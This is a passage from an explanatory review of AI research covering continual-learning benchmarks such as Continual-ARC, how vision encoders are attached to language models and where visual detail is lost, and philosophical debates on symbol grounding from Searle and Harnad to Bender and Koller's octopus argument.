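EBR-bench repeats a single game, so it cannot show whether a system has learned anything useful for other tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separately measures how well an agent learns a repeated task and whether that learning helps with other tasks, using the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC. Over 200 rounds, an agent sees 25 puzzle rules eight times each, with gaps between visits and a new grid every time, so a stored answer is useless. It can ask for worked examples or submit answers. Each example and each wrong answer uses one point, and failing a puzzle uses the full budget of 16. An agent that solves a puzzle after two examples and one wrong answer has used 3 points, or about 19 percent of the budget.

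Afterwards the team freezes the whole system, including its notes, and tests it on new grids for the 25 familiar rules and on 100 unfamiliar puzzles. For each test, the share saved is

S = (U_0 − U) / U_0

where U is the average spending with accumulated experience and U_0 the average spending of the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle. The first two models below are Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, mostly in a harness called prime-agent.

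| What the system keeps | Familiar rules, Qwen | Familiar rules, GLM | Unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | 25% | about 0 |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 3% | 74% | no measurable saving |
| Copies of the worked examples | 37% | 44% | about 0 |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 81% | no measurable saving |
| Changes to the weights | 57% | not tested | 29% |

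On their own, both models did worse with notes than a simple program that stored the worked examples and showed them again. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness put only six notes in its input and chose them without information about which puzzle came next. As a result, the input included the right rule on only 40 of 154 return visits.

Other combinations of model and harness failed for different reasons. Prime-agent kept notes for later sessions only if the model marked them as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did. A second harness loaded its notes on every return visit, but they held only general advice, which saved nothing. A third harness never moved anything into long-term memory. Asking the models to store notes liberally let GPT-6 Luna in prime-agent save 42 percent on familiar rules, but made no measurable difference in the other two harnesses.

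The expert guidance was much more specific. Its instructions were to write a Python program for each rule, check it against the worked examples, save it under that puzzle's name and run it next time. With this guidance, GPT-6 Luna saved 62 to 72 percent on familiar rules in all three harnesses. Qwen was still too weak to benefit on its own. It saved 34 percent only when it had the guidance and used notes that GLM had written under the same guidance.

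These notes work because the agent can test them before saving them and the harness can find them by name. The guidance came from people who knew that every puzzle's rule can be written as a program, and that a wrong rule would fail on the examples. Office work seldom allows such a clear test. For example, a note that a client prefers short reports could be wrong for months before anyone noticed.

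Notes that help with one task can also hinder an agent on another. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues list avoiding interference from irrelevant experience among the aims of continual learning. Their benchmark uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test whether agents can reuse and combine what they have learned. But Lenton and colleagues point out that its tasks appear once or return unchanged. An agent that does better on an identical task may have learned a general method or just remembered the answer.

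*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measured this interference in a code-repair test. Its agent saved only instructions that had passed tests. The agent scored 0.816 on average when it retrieved instructions only for the kind of task they came from, and 0.713 when all tasks shared one memory. In a larger set of runs, separate memories beat shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so sharing memory was slightly worse than never updating it. This resembles interference between weights, except that the harness can prevent it by leaving instructions out of the input.

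Continual-ARC may also understate how well ordinary notes work in practice. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds, and every memory set-up beat the same harness without memory. Some of the tasks depended on procedural rules from earlier sessions, which are easier to put in a note than an abstract rule about coloured grids. Adding an elaborate memory system again did not always help, and in 11 of 50 comparisons it led to a lower score than the harness's built-in memory alone.

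### Whether memory and long context are enough

If learning means improving with practice, the EBR-bench results show that a frozen model with memory can now learn. High scores alone are weaker evidence of learning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 and nearly 100 percent with a custom adapter, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, but neither score measures how much playing one game helped with the next.

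Continual learning requires more than improving at one task. It also requires keeping old abilities, which is partly easy for a frozen model because its weights don't change. New lessons are less secure, since compaction, a failed search or a misleading note can make them useless. Beyond recalling lessons, *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* requires a system to replace outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old knowledge and recognise what it does not know. The migration in the database task and the ignored evidence in the disease studies show that models of early 2026 often failed at the first two of these three.

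A model with frozen weights cannot lose plasticity, but its progress can still stall. The models that played 18 games of Earthborne Rangers did little better than those that played ten. Longer sequences of varied work also remain difficult. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents long series of office tasks in which they must pass each level to reach the next, and concludes that continual learning is a key challenge for current harnesses.

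The case for memory alone is weakest on transfer to new tasks. The ARC puzzles share a library of 160 basic operations, so an agent could have stored these and combined them to solve unfamiliar puzzles. None of the note-taking systems in Continual-ARC measurably did so. Qwen did no better on new puzzles even when it had the programs and notes that GLM had written while solving 98 percent of the puzzles in the sequence. CLIN's improvement on new science tasks shows that written lessons can sometimes transfer, though those tasks took place in the same simulated world.

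Training Qwen's weights worked better. After each round, Lenton and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter to imitate GLM's responses in the situations Qwen had met. Qwen then solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 18 before training. This doesn't cleanly establish that training weights is better than keeping notes, because the training needed a stronger teacher that had been given the expert guidance, and the student was a small model working on the easiest edition of ARC. Some of the improvement also came from using the harness better. Before training, Qwen solved 31 of the puzzles in a simple loop without tools, more than the 18 it solved in the harness, so the harness had been lowering its score. Giving the untrained model the expert guidance raised its score in the harness to between 22 and 33, still well below its score after training.

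## Adding a new sense to a trained language model

All the methods so far gave the model new information as text. A photograph is a grid of colour values, and a model trained only on text has no tokens for it. Developers can still turn a trained language model into a vision-language model, usually by adding a separate network that converts images into vectors the model can process. The strengths and failures of vision-language models show how far a trained network can adapt to a new modality, or kind of input.

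### From pixels to the language model

The usual design has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector converts those vectors to the length of the language model's embeddings, and the language model processes them alongside the text. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, connected an encoder called BEiT to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. With a ten-token question, the data changes shape as follows:

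| Stage | Shape |
|---|---|
| Image, with three colour values per pixel | 224 × 224 × 3 |
| Patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 196 × 768 |
| Encoder output | 196 × 1,024 |
| Projector output | 196 × 4,096 |
| Image and question together | 206 × 4,096 |

The projector here is a single 1,024 × 4,096 matrix with about 4.2 million weights. It outputs 196 vectors, which take up as many places in the input as 196 tokens of text but need not match any word in the vocabulary.

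Newer models often shorten the sequence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses 14-pixel patches and merges each 2 × 2 block into one vector of 3,584 numbers (*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). An image of 448 × 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches but only 256 vectors for the language model. Merging saves computation but can lose detail.

The image normally comes before the question, and tokens cannot attend to later tokens. The network therefore processes a street scene before it receives a question about the traffic light or a parked car. It has to select the relevant part of the image later, when it processes the question and answer tokens.

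### What frozen language models could already use

Early experiments left the language model unchanged. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) froze all 7 billion weights of a language model and trained only an image encoder, using about 3 million captioned images. The encoder reduced each image to two vectors, and was trained to make the language model likely to produce the right caption when given those vectors.

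The system, called Frozen, could then do things that the captions had not taught it. When shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen could name the Wright brothers. The captions used general words such as "person" instead of names, so this fact must have come from the language model's training on text. Frozen could also learn new words from its input. After seeing five pictures each of a "dax" and a "blicket", it named a new picture correctly 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With five new words instead of two, it did no better than chance.

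On a standard set of questions about photographs, Frozen scored 29.5 percent with no worked examples in its input and 38.2 percent with four. The same system trained on blacked-out images scored 26.2 and 33.3 percent, so most of Frozen's correct answers did not require the picture.

Merullo and colleagues simplified the translation further by fixing the encoder as well and training only the projector matrix. They compared three encoders that had learned from different amounts of language. CLIP had learned to match images with captions, another encoder to sort images into named categories, and BEiT only to fill in hidden parts of images. The language model correctly named the animal in a picture 59 percent of the time with CLIP, 43 percent with the encoder trained on categories, and 13 percent with BEiT. But when it named the wrong animal, that animal was about as similar to the right one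 with BEiT as with CLIP. It might call a squirrel a rabbit, for example, so BEiT still conveyed the general kind of animal even though its training included no language.

These successes show that the strict claim, that a trained model cannot take on a new modality, is wrong. But the language models in these experiments learned nothing. The encoder or projector learned to produce vectors that the existing weights could already use, much as training the embedding of a new word can bring out an ability the network already has. This works for "squirrel", because a language model has learned a great deal about squirrels from text. It may not work for the exact position of a point on the squirrel's tail, which text seldom describes. The results are therefore still consistent with a weaker claim, that adding vision late gives a model access mainly to what language has prepared it to use.

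### Where the visual detail goes missing

When a vision-language model gets such a detail wrong, the encoder may have discarded it, the projector may have lost it, or the language model may have failed to use it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities with tasks that need little knowledge beyond the image. In one, a dot marks a point in the first picture, and the model must say which of four labelled dots marks the matching point in the second. They also answered the same questions from the encoder alone, by choosing the dot whose vector was most similar to the first dot's, and gave the whole model a blank image to see how it answered without visual information.

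These are the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, connected to the language model Vicuna:

| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching the same point in two views | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching parts with the same use | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
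| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

The encoder had the information. Fu and colleagues repeated their direct readout after the projector and through the language model's layers, and it mostly still worked until nearly the last layer. They also tried to improve the prompt by training up to ten extra input vectors on 1,000 examples, but this helped only slightly.

The team then trained each part separately on 5,000 examples per task, using low-rank adapters to adjust the same number of weights in each. Training the language model helped most. It also reduced a bias towards particular answer letters, which the team measured as

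distance = ½ Σ |p(letter) − q(letter)|

Here p is how often the model chooses a letter and q is how often that letter is correct. If the right answers are spread evenly over A to D and a model always answers A, the distance is 0.75. On the task of matching parts of similar objects, the distance was originally 0.34. It was 0.08 after training the language model and 0.39 after training either of the model's other parts.

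The comparison slightly favors the direct readout. The researchers chose which vectors it compared, while the language model had to find the dots and work out the procedure. In the main experiments, the language model had also never been adapted to images. Still, the researchers found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the parts to work together.

The gap persists in newer models. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could copy a grid of coloured squares as a table of numbers. With three colours, GPT-5-mini perfectly copied 97.3 percent of 6 × 6 grids but no 9 × 9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash perfectly copied 97.3 percent of 9 × 9 grids but no 20 × 20 grids. On 12 × 12 grids, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B got 35 percent of squares right, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Yet a small probe trained on the output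 of Qwen's encoder correctly read every square of 32 × 32 grids.

Part of this gap exists because the probe had trained on grids and the full models had not. Having to write out the answer also contributes to the gap. The open models' errors increased towards the right and bottom of the grid, as if they were losing their place during a long answer. The probe also read the encoder's output before patches were merged, so this experiment cannot separate losses in the projector from failures in the language model.

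Encoders also lose detail. On 64 × 64 grids, where four squares share each patch, the probe's accuracy fell to 55 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69 percent for InternVL3.5-8B. But improving the encoder is not enough. The 38-billion-weight InternVL has a much larger encoder than the 14-billion-weight version, and probes could recover more from it, yet the whole model got only 40 percent of squares right on 12 × 12 grids, compared with 46 percent for the smaller model.

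Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often ordinary mistakes have this cause. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. If a model called a red traffic light green, their probe checked whether "red" outranked other colours in the model's representations of that part of the image. They concluded that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4 percent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

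Since a probe can be wrong, they also calculated a minimum:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − m / m_blurred

Here m is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and m_blurred is the same share after the researchers blur or partly hide the object. Suppose m is 20 percent and m_blurred is 80 percent. If the probe finds no evidence in at least 80 percent of the cases where it is truly absent, those cases can make up at most a quarter of the errors, because a larger share would push m above 20 percent. In at least 75 percent of the errors, then, the model had the evidence but didn't use it. The actual minimums were 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen. Both assume that the probe finds no evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when the object is blurred or partly hidden.

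Interventions support the diagnosis. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object, this corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved accuracy without training in four model families by highlighting the regions that the deeper layers already attended to. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) used a probe to find the direction in which a small InternVL model represented the number of objects. Pushing the representation moderately along that direction improved counting, but pushing it too far made counting worse.

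A language model can largely make up for image vectors that carry too little context, according to *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025). *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that, on tasks that require outlining objects, visual information built up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply.

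More suitable training can close much of the gap without a new design. *DepthLM* fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model to state distances as text, and the model became about as accurate as specialised vision models. This required marking the relevant pixel on the image and accounting for differences between cameras, since a zoom lens makes a distant object look near. *VLM3* reports that standard models can also match specialised ones at finding corresponding points, one of the tasks on which Fu and colleagues' models had done no better than guessing. Those models therefore failed because they had lacked training that rewarded the use of such details, not because adding vision late imposes a permanent limit.

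### What visual training does to older skills

Training the language model on images can make it forget what it learned earlier, as any fine-tuning can. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained their language model along with the encoder, the score on questions about photographs fell from 29.5 to 24.0 percent. They attribute the drop to the small number of captions compared with the text in pretraining. Keeping the language model fixed avoids this forgetting and leaves its answers to plain text unchanged, but it also rules out the training that helped most in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

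Even when a model keeps its knowledge, it may have difficulty recalling it from a picture. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found that models recalled about half as many facts about something when shown a picture of it as when given its name. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues) proposes that the model must identify what is in the picture before it can retrieve the fact, and that if identification takes too many layers, it finishes after the layers that normally retrieve facts.

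Models can also rely on remembered answers instead of the image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known optical illusions so that the correct answer changed, and many models gave the same answer as before.

Learning to see does not automatically improve a model's handling of text either. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines versions of Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral that did better on a task presented as an image than on the same task presented as text. The models failed to use their visual representations for the text version, though self-distillation could help. *Youtu-VL* (2026) attributes models' neglect of visual detail to the usual training objective, which treats images only as input. Its model is trained to predict visual content as well as text, so ignoring visual detail increases the loss.

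### Late addition or joint training

Another option is to train on images and text together from the start. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to compare two designs. In late fusion, a separate encoder processes the image before the model combines it with the text. In early fusion, a single transformer processes both, with only one linear layer to convert the image patches. Both designs learned from scratch in the main comparison, so it tests whether a separate encoder helps, not whether adding vision to a trained model does.

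The team estimated training compute as C = 6ND for early fusion, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, and added the encoder's share for late fusion. In both designs the loss was proportional to about C^−0.049, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 percent. For every tenfold increase in compute, the best model size grew by a factor of 4.3 with late fusion and 3.4 with early fusion. Early-fusion models trained faster and used less memory. On five sets of questions about images, fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6 percent with early fusion and 46.8 percent with late fusion.

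In a smaller experiment, Shukor and colleagues compared adding images to a trained language model with training on images and text together from the start. One model started from a billion-weight language model that had already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text, and the other started from random weights. Both then trained on the same mixture of images and text. The model that started from random weights caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with images. Joint training therefore required less training overall, since a trillion tokens is less than half of what the first model had used before it saw an image. But a developer who already has a good language model would need less additional training to add vision to it than to start again. The experiment measured only the loss, so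 it doesn't show whether joint training would have prevented failures like those that Fu and colleagues found.

### Visual abilities that text prepares

Adding vision after text training works as well as it does partly because models learn skills from text that are useful for vision. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then trained each model on the same million captioned images, followed by the same 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of which involved images. Models that were larger or had trained on more text generally answered questions about images better, although none had seen images during pretraining. Their ability to read text and charts in images depended more on model size than on the amount of pretraining text.

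To find out which text mattered, the team trained 16 models with 3 billion weights, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. The models that did best on spatial questions, counting and visual puzzles were trained either on text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text that describes the visible world, such as writing about art and food. A little visual description was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping, while adding more reasoning text kept improving the results.

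Han and colleagues therefore distinguish reasoning about what is in an image from perceiving it. Training on code can prepare a model to reason through a visual puzzle. Perception benefits from a broad mix of text, but depends more on the encoder and the visual training data. This is consistent with *DepthLM*, in which new visual training taught a model to use details that its encoder already supplied. Han and colleagues also found that models could answer some visual questions through language alone, so higher scores do not always mean better vision.

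### Senses with little paired text

Captioned data is easier to find for images than for touch or robot movement. Shukor and colleagues could draw on about 3 billion captioned images, but people rarely write captions for the pressure on a fingertip or the angle of a robot's elbow.

BEiT is the closest parallel among these experiments because it learned from images without any words. When its projector was trained on the same captions, it passed on broad similarities but few exact names. Merullo and colleagues also tested a version of BEiT that had additionally trained on labelled categories. It scored 45.3 for captions of varied objects, compared with 18.9 for the original and 43.9 for CLIP. A touch encoder might also benefit from labels such as "wet" or "rough", even without full descriptions. If the encoder already captures the relevant detail, a narrow skill may need only thousands of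 examples, such as the 5,000 per task that Fu and colleagues used.

These figures are a weak guide to robot movement, which the model has to produce as well as interpret. A caption such as "Pick up the cup" leaves out the forces and joint angles the robot needs, so captions alone could not teach them. The image experiments also do not show how many recorded movements would be enough.

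## The symbol-grounding problem and what text alone can teach

Some philosophers and linguists argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any word means, and the limits of captions are one case of this broader objection. The objection mixes the issue of reference, or which thing in the world a word picks out, with the issue of ability, such as telling a cup from a bowl.

### From the Chinese room to the dictionary

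In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules and passes out answers so good that the people outside think a Chinese speaker is in there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly like this:

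1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then anything that runs the right program for Chinese understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore running the right program is not enough.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Some critics object that his ignorance wouldn't show that no other mind understood Chinese. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the answer would not describe Searle, so any mind that understood the question would be separate from his. Other critics accept the argument for a computer shut in a room, but think a robot with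 cameras and arms could learn about hamburgers the way a child does.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, narrowed the question to how symbols get their meaning. His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more symbols. This would be hard for an adult, although codebreakers have done similar things by drawing on a language they already knew and on their experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning a first language, because nothing would connect the symbols to anything but other symbols. A footnote adds that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, which applies directly to a model trained on text.

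Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A person sees many horses and learns, from feedback, which features separate them from mules and donkeys. "Horse" is then the name for whatever has those features. A person who has learned "stripes" in the same way can recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes". Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024) distinguishes this direct grounding through the senses from indirect grounding through words.

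Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features, and held that networks did not have the grounding problem because they are not symbol systems. But the networks he proposed received sensory input. A transformer trained on text receives tokens, whose numbers are as arbitrary as the shapes of Chinese characters to someone who can't read them.

Harnad also said that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for theories of the mind and not for AI in general. Engineers would have no reason to ask for more than symbols if symbols alone could produce all the performance they want. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

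### How many words need grounding

Not every word has to be grounded through the senses. Someone who knows what "horse" and "stripes" mean can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". In a dictionary of only five words, one can work out by hand the smallest set that must be grounded so that the rest can be learned from their definitions.

| Word | Definition | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
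| zebra | a horse with stripes | horse, stripe |
| horse | like a donkey | donkey |
| donkey | like a horse | horse |
| stripe | a line | line |
| line | a stripe | stripe |

Someone who knows none of these words can learn nothing from the table. If they learn "horse" by seeing horses, they can work out "donkey", but they still can't work out "zebra", because "stripe" and "line" define only each other. Seeing donkeys as well would not help. They need one word from the horse–donkey loop and one from the stripe–line loop. The smallest sufficient set therefore has two words, and there are four such sets, one of which is "horse" and "stripe".

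*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that, in a dictionary of any size, a set of grounded words is enough to learn all the others if and only if it contains at least one word from every loop of definitions. If a loop contains no grounded word, the reader can't learn any word in it without already knowing another word in it. If every loop contains a grounded word, the remaining unknown words form no loops, so at least one of them must have a definition made up entirely of known words. Once the reader learns that word, the same reasoning applies to the words that are left.

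Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, applied this rule to four English dictionaries with between about 47,000 and 248,000 words. They removed every word that no definition uses, then repeated this with the remaining words until they could remove no more. This left 7 to 12 percent of each dictionary. The smallest sufficient set was about 1 percent of the dictionary, or some 500 words out of 50,000. As in the toy example, each dictionary has many such sets of equal size.

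These numbers depend on some generous assumptions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and treated a definition as an unordered list of its main words. They also assumed that a definition is enough to convey a word's meaning, but a definition such as "like a horse" would not help anybody tell a donkey from a mule. They say that a grounded set would be enough in principle, though not necessarily in practice.

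Still, if the estimate is roughly right, most word meanings can be learned from other words once a small part of the vocabulary is grounded. A model trained only on text lacks that grounded part, but a modest amount of perceptual training might supply it. This fits the finding that Frozen, after training on captioned images, could name the Wright brothers when shown an aeroplane.

### The octopus argument

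Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, brought Harnad's problem to language models. Their argument has the following steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms, such as written words, and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.
4. Therefore a system trained only on forms cannot learn meaning.

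The "something outside language" is what a speaker wants to achieve, such as getting a window opened. Bender and Koller write the relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent it can serve. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

They support the third step with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. When a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has nothing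 useful to say.

The story contains two predictions. The first is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects, and nothing since 2020 has refuted this for a system that has received only text. The second is that its conversation would eventually break down. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with the story about the bear and the sticks in 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) pointed out that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say. Their argument underestimated how well a network can generalise from text to new situations.

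Bender and Koller wrote that if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and one would have to say that translation does not require understanding. That answer preserves their conclusion, but if a system can translate, converse and give advice without meaning, then a lack of meaning is less of an obstacle to general AI.

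The argument also covers fewer systems than it once did. Another of its thought experiments involves a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program's inputs and outputs, and must say what a program will do. Bender and Koller accept that tests in the code would provide partial grounding. Many developers now train models by running the programs the models write, which provides much more grounding.

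Researchers were already divided before ChatGPT on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers agreed that it could in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning without reference

One reply denies that meaning has to involve anything outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people can think about a perpetual motion machine, though the phrase refers to nothing. Even for ordinary objects, knowing what typical examples look like is not enough to know what the word means. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. It counts as a stamp because somebody pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. In this view, called conceptual role theory,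 a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, so a model that connects "stamp" in the right ways with "payment", "letter" and "delivery" already has part of the meaning.

Text can teach these relations because people's concepts shape what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity causes. They treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role, and say reference matters for some concepts and not others. On this view, the octopus knows a good deal about coconuts but lacks part of the concept, including what coconuts look like.

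The difficulty is that the same relations between words can fit the world in more than one way. Suppose someone swapped the words "left" and "right" in every text ever written. A model trained on the result would be the same as before, except that the two words would have changed places. The relations would be unchanged, and only something outside the text could show which word goes with which hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the general form of this objection when they ask what picks out the network of relations that is appropriate for our world. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that they never claimed reference was irrelevant, and that the model knows most of what there is to know about left and right, but a robot told to turn left also needs to know which side the word refers to.

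### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Another reply accepts that meaning requires reference, but holds that text can supply it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand while a student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants' pattern is not about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. His message is false, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

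Suppose all Luke knows about Peano comes from a short, mistaken article, and his one substantial belief about him is really true of Gödel. Luke still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because he learned it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this account, known as externalism, long before language models existed. Applied to a model, it means that the training text is more than form, because its words have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories.

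The remaining dispute is whether a language model belongs to the community. One objection is that a speaker must intend to use a word as other speakers do. Requiring conscious thought about reference would exclude small children, who plainly can refer. If an implicit intention is enough, it's unclear whether models have one, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open. They end by imagining Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. This is suggestive, but readers may be crediting Izzy with intentions because he is human.

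Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, this kind of reference doesn't require the ability to recognise the thing referred to. A person can refer to elms without being able to identify one for a forester. A model's word "coconut" might likewise refer to coconuts although the model could not find one on a beach.

### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different things, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate as follows.

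| Kind | What it connects | Example for the word "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | What a dog looks like |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The interpretations of people in a conversation | Both speakers mean the same thing by "dog" |
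| Epistemic | A word and stored information | Facts about dogs in a database |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" by Mollo and Millière distinguishes five kinds of grounding and argues that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, since the other four connect representations to more representations. Harnad's own solution falls short by this standard because it links the word "horse" to an image of a horse without explaining what makes the image about horses. Harnad saw no difficulty there, because real horses cause the images.

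Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that referential grounding takes both a causal connection to the thing represented and a history of selection or learning that gives the internal state a function. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it doesn't represent fire, because a representation must be capable of error. That requires a function, meaning something the state is supposed to do. For example, certain neurons in the brain's visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution selected them because they do. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it has misrepresented the scene.

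A text-only model has the causal connection through the people who wrote its training data. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they know only from what others have said or written. The function is harder to find, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token whether or not the text is true. But developers also commonly train models on human ratings that favour truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a model the function of stating facts correctly, so that when it says something false, it fails to perform that function. A model trained this way can meet both conditions without a camera or a body.

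Coelho Mollo and Millière add a thought experiment to show that senses would not be enough either. In it, implants record everything people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network is trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would thoroughly connect words to sights and movements, but it would still only be predicting data that people had produced, as a language model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, and that the network would probably be more capable as a result.

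The argument's weak point is its appeal to ratings, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake, training will favour it, so the model's function might be to satisfy raters rather than to describe the world. Automatic checks, such as running a program, avoid this problem but apply to few of the things people talk about.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the idea that a system could solve the grounding problem by meeting conditions on its representations. In that account, living organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and simple animals do so without any representational content. Present language models would therefore lack grounding, but the account doesn't identify any task that they must fail at.

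### Colour in text and in perception

These arguments leave open how much perceptual information text contains, which researchers can measure. Colour is a convenient test because its structure is well understood. The colour space CIELAB gives every colour three coordinates, one for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow, chosen so that distances roughly match how different two colours look:

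distance = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

Pure red is at about (53, 80, 67), a standard orange at (75, 24, 79) and pure blue at (32, 79, −108). Red is therefore 61 units from orange and 176 from blue, and orange is 200 from blue. Suppose that in a language model, the internal vector for "red" is 0.3 from "orange" and 0.6 from "blue", and "orange" is 0.7 from "blue". The distances differ in size, but they rank the three pairs in the same order. With only three pairs, this would happen by chance one time in six, so a real test needs many more colours.

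Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the arrangement of colour words in models trained on text corresponds to CIELAB, probably because people use words for similar colours in similar contexts. The models of that time were far smaller than today's.

In a related 2022 experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could use such structure. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the researchers gave GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red, and then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, though it might have memorised some codes from web pages, which often list them. But in a similar test with directions in a grid, it still generalised when the researchers rotated the whole grid, so that the usual meanings of the words would have given wrong answers. Examples of a few words seem to have been enough to fix the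 meanings of the others, much as in the five-word dictionary.

### Where text falls short

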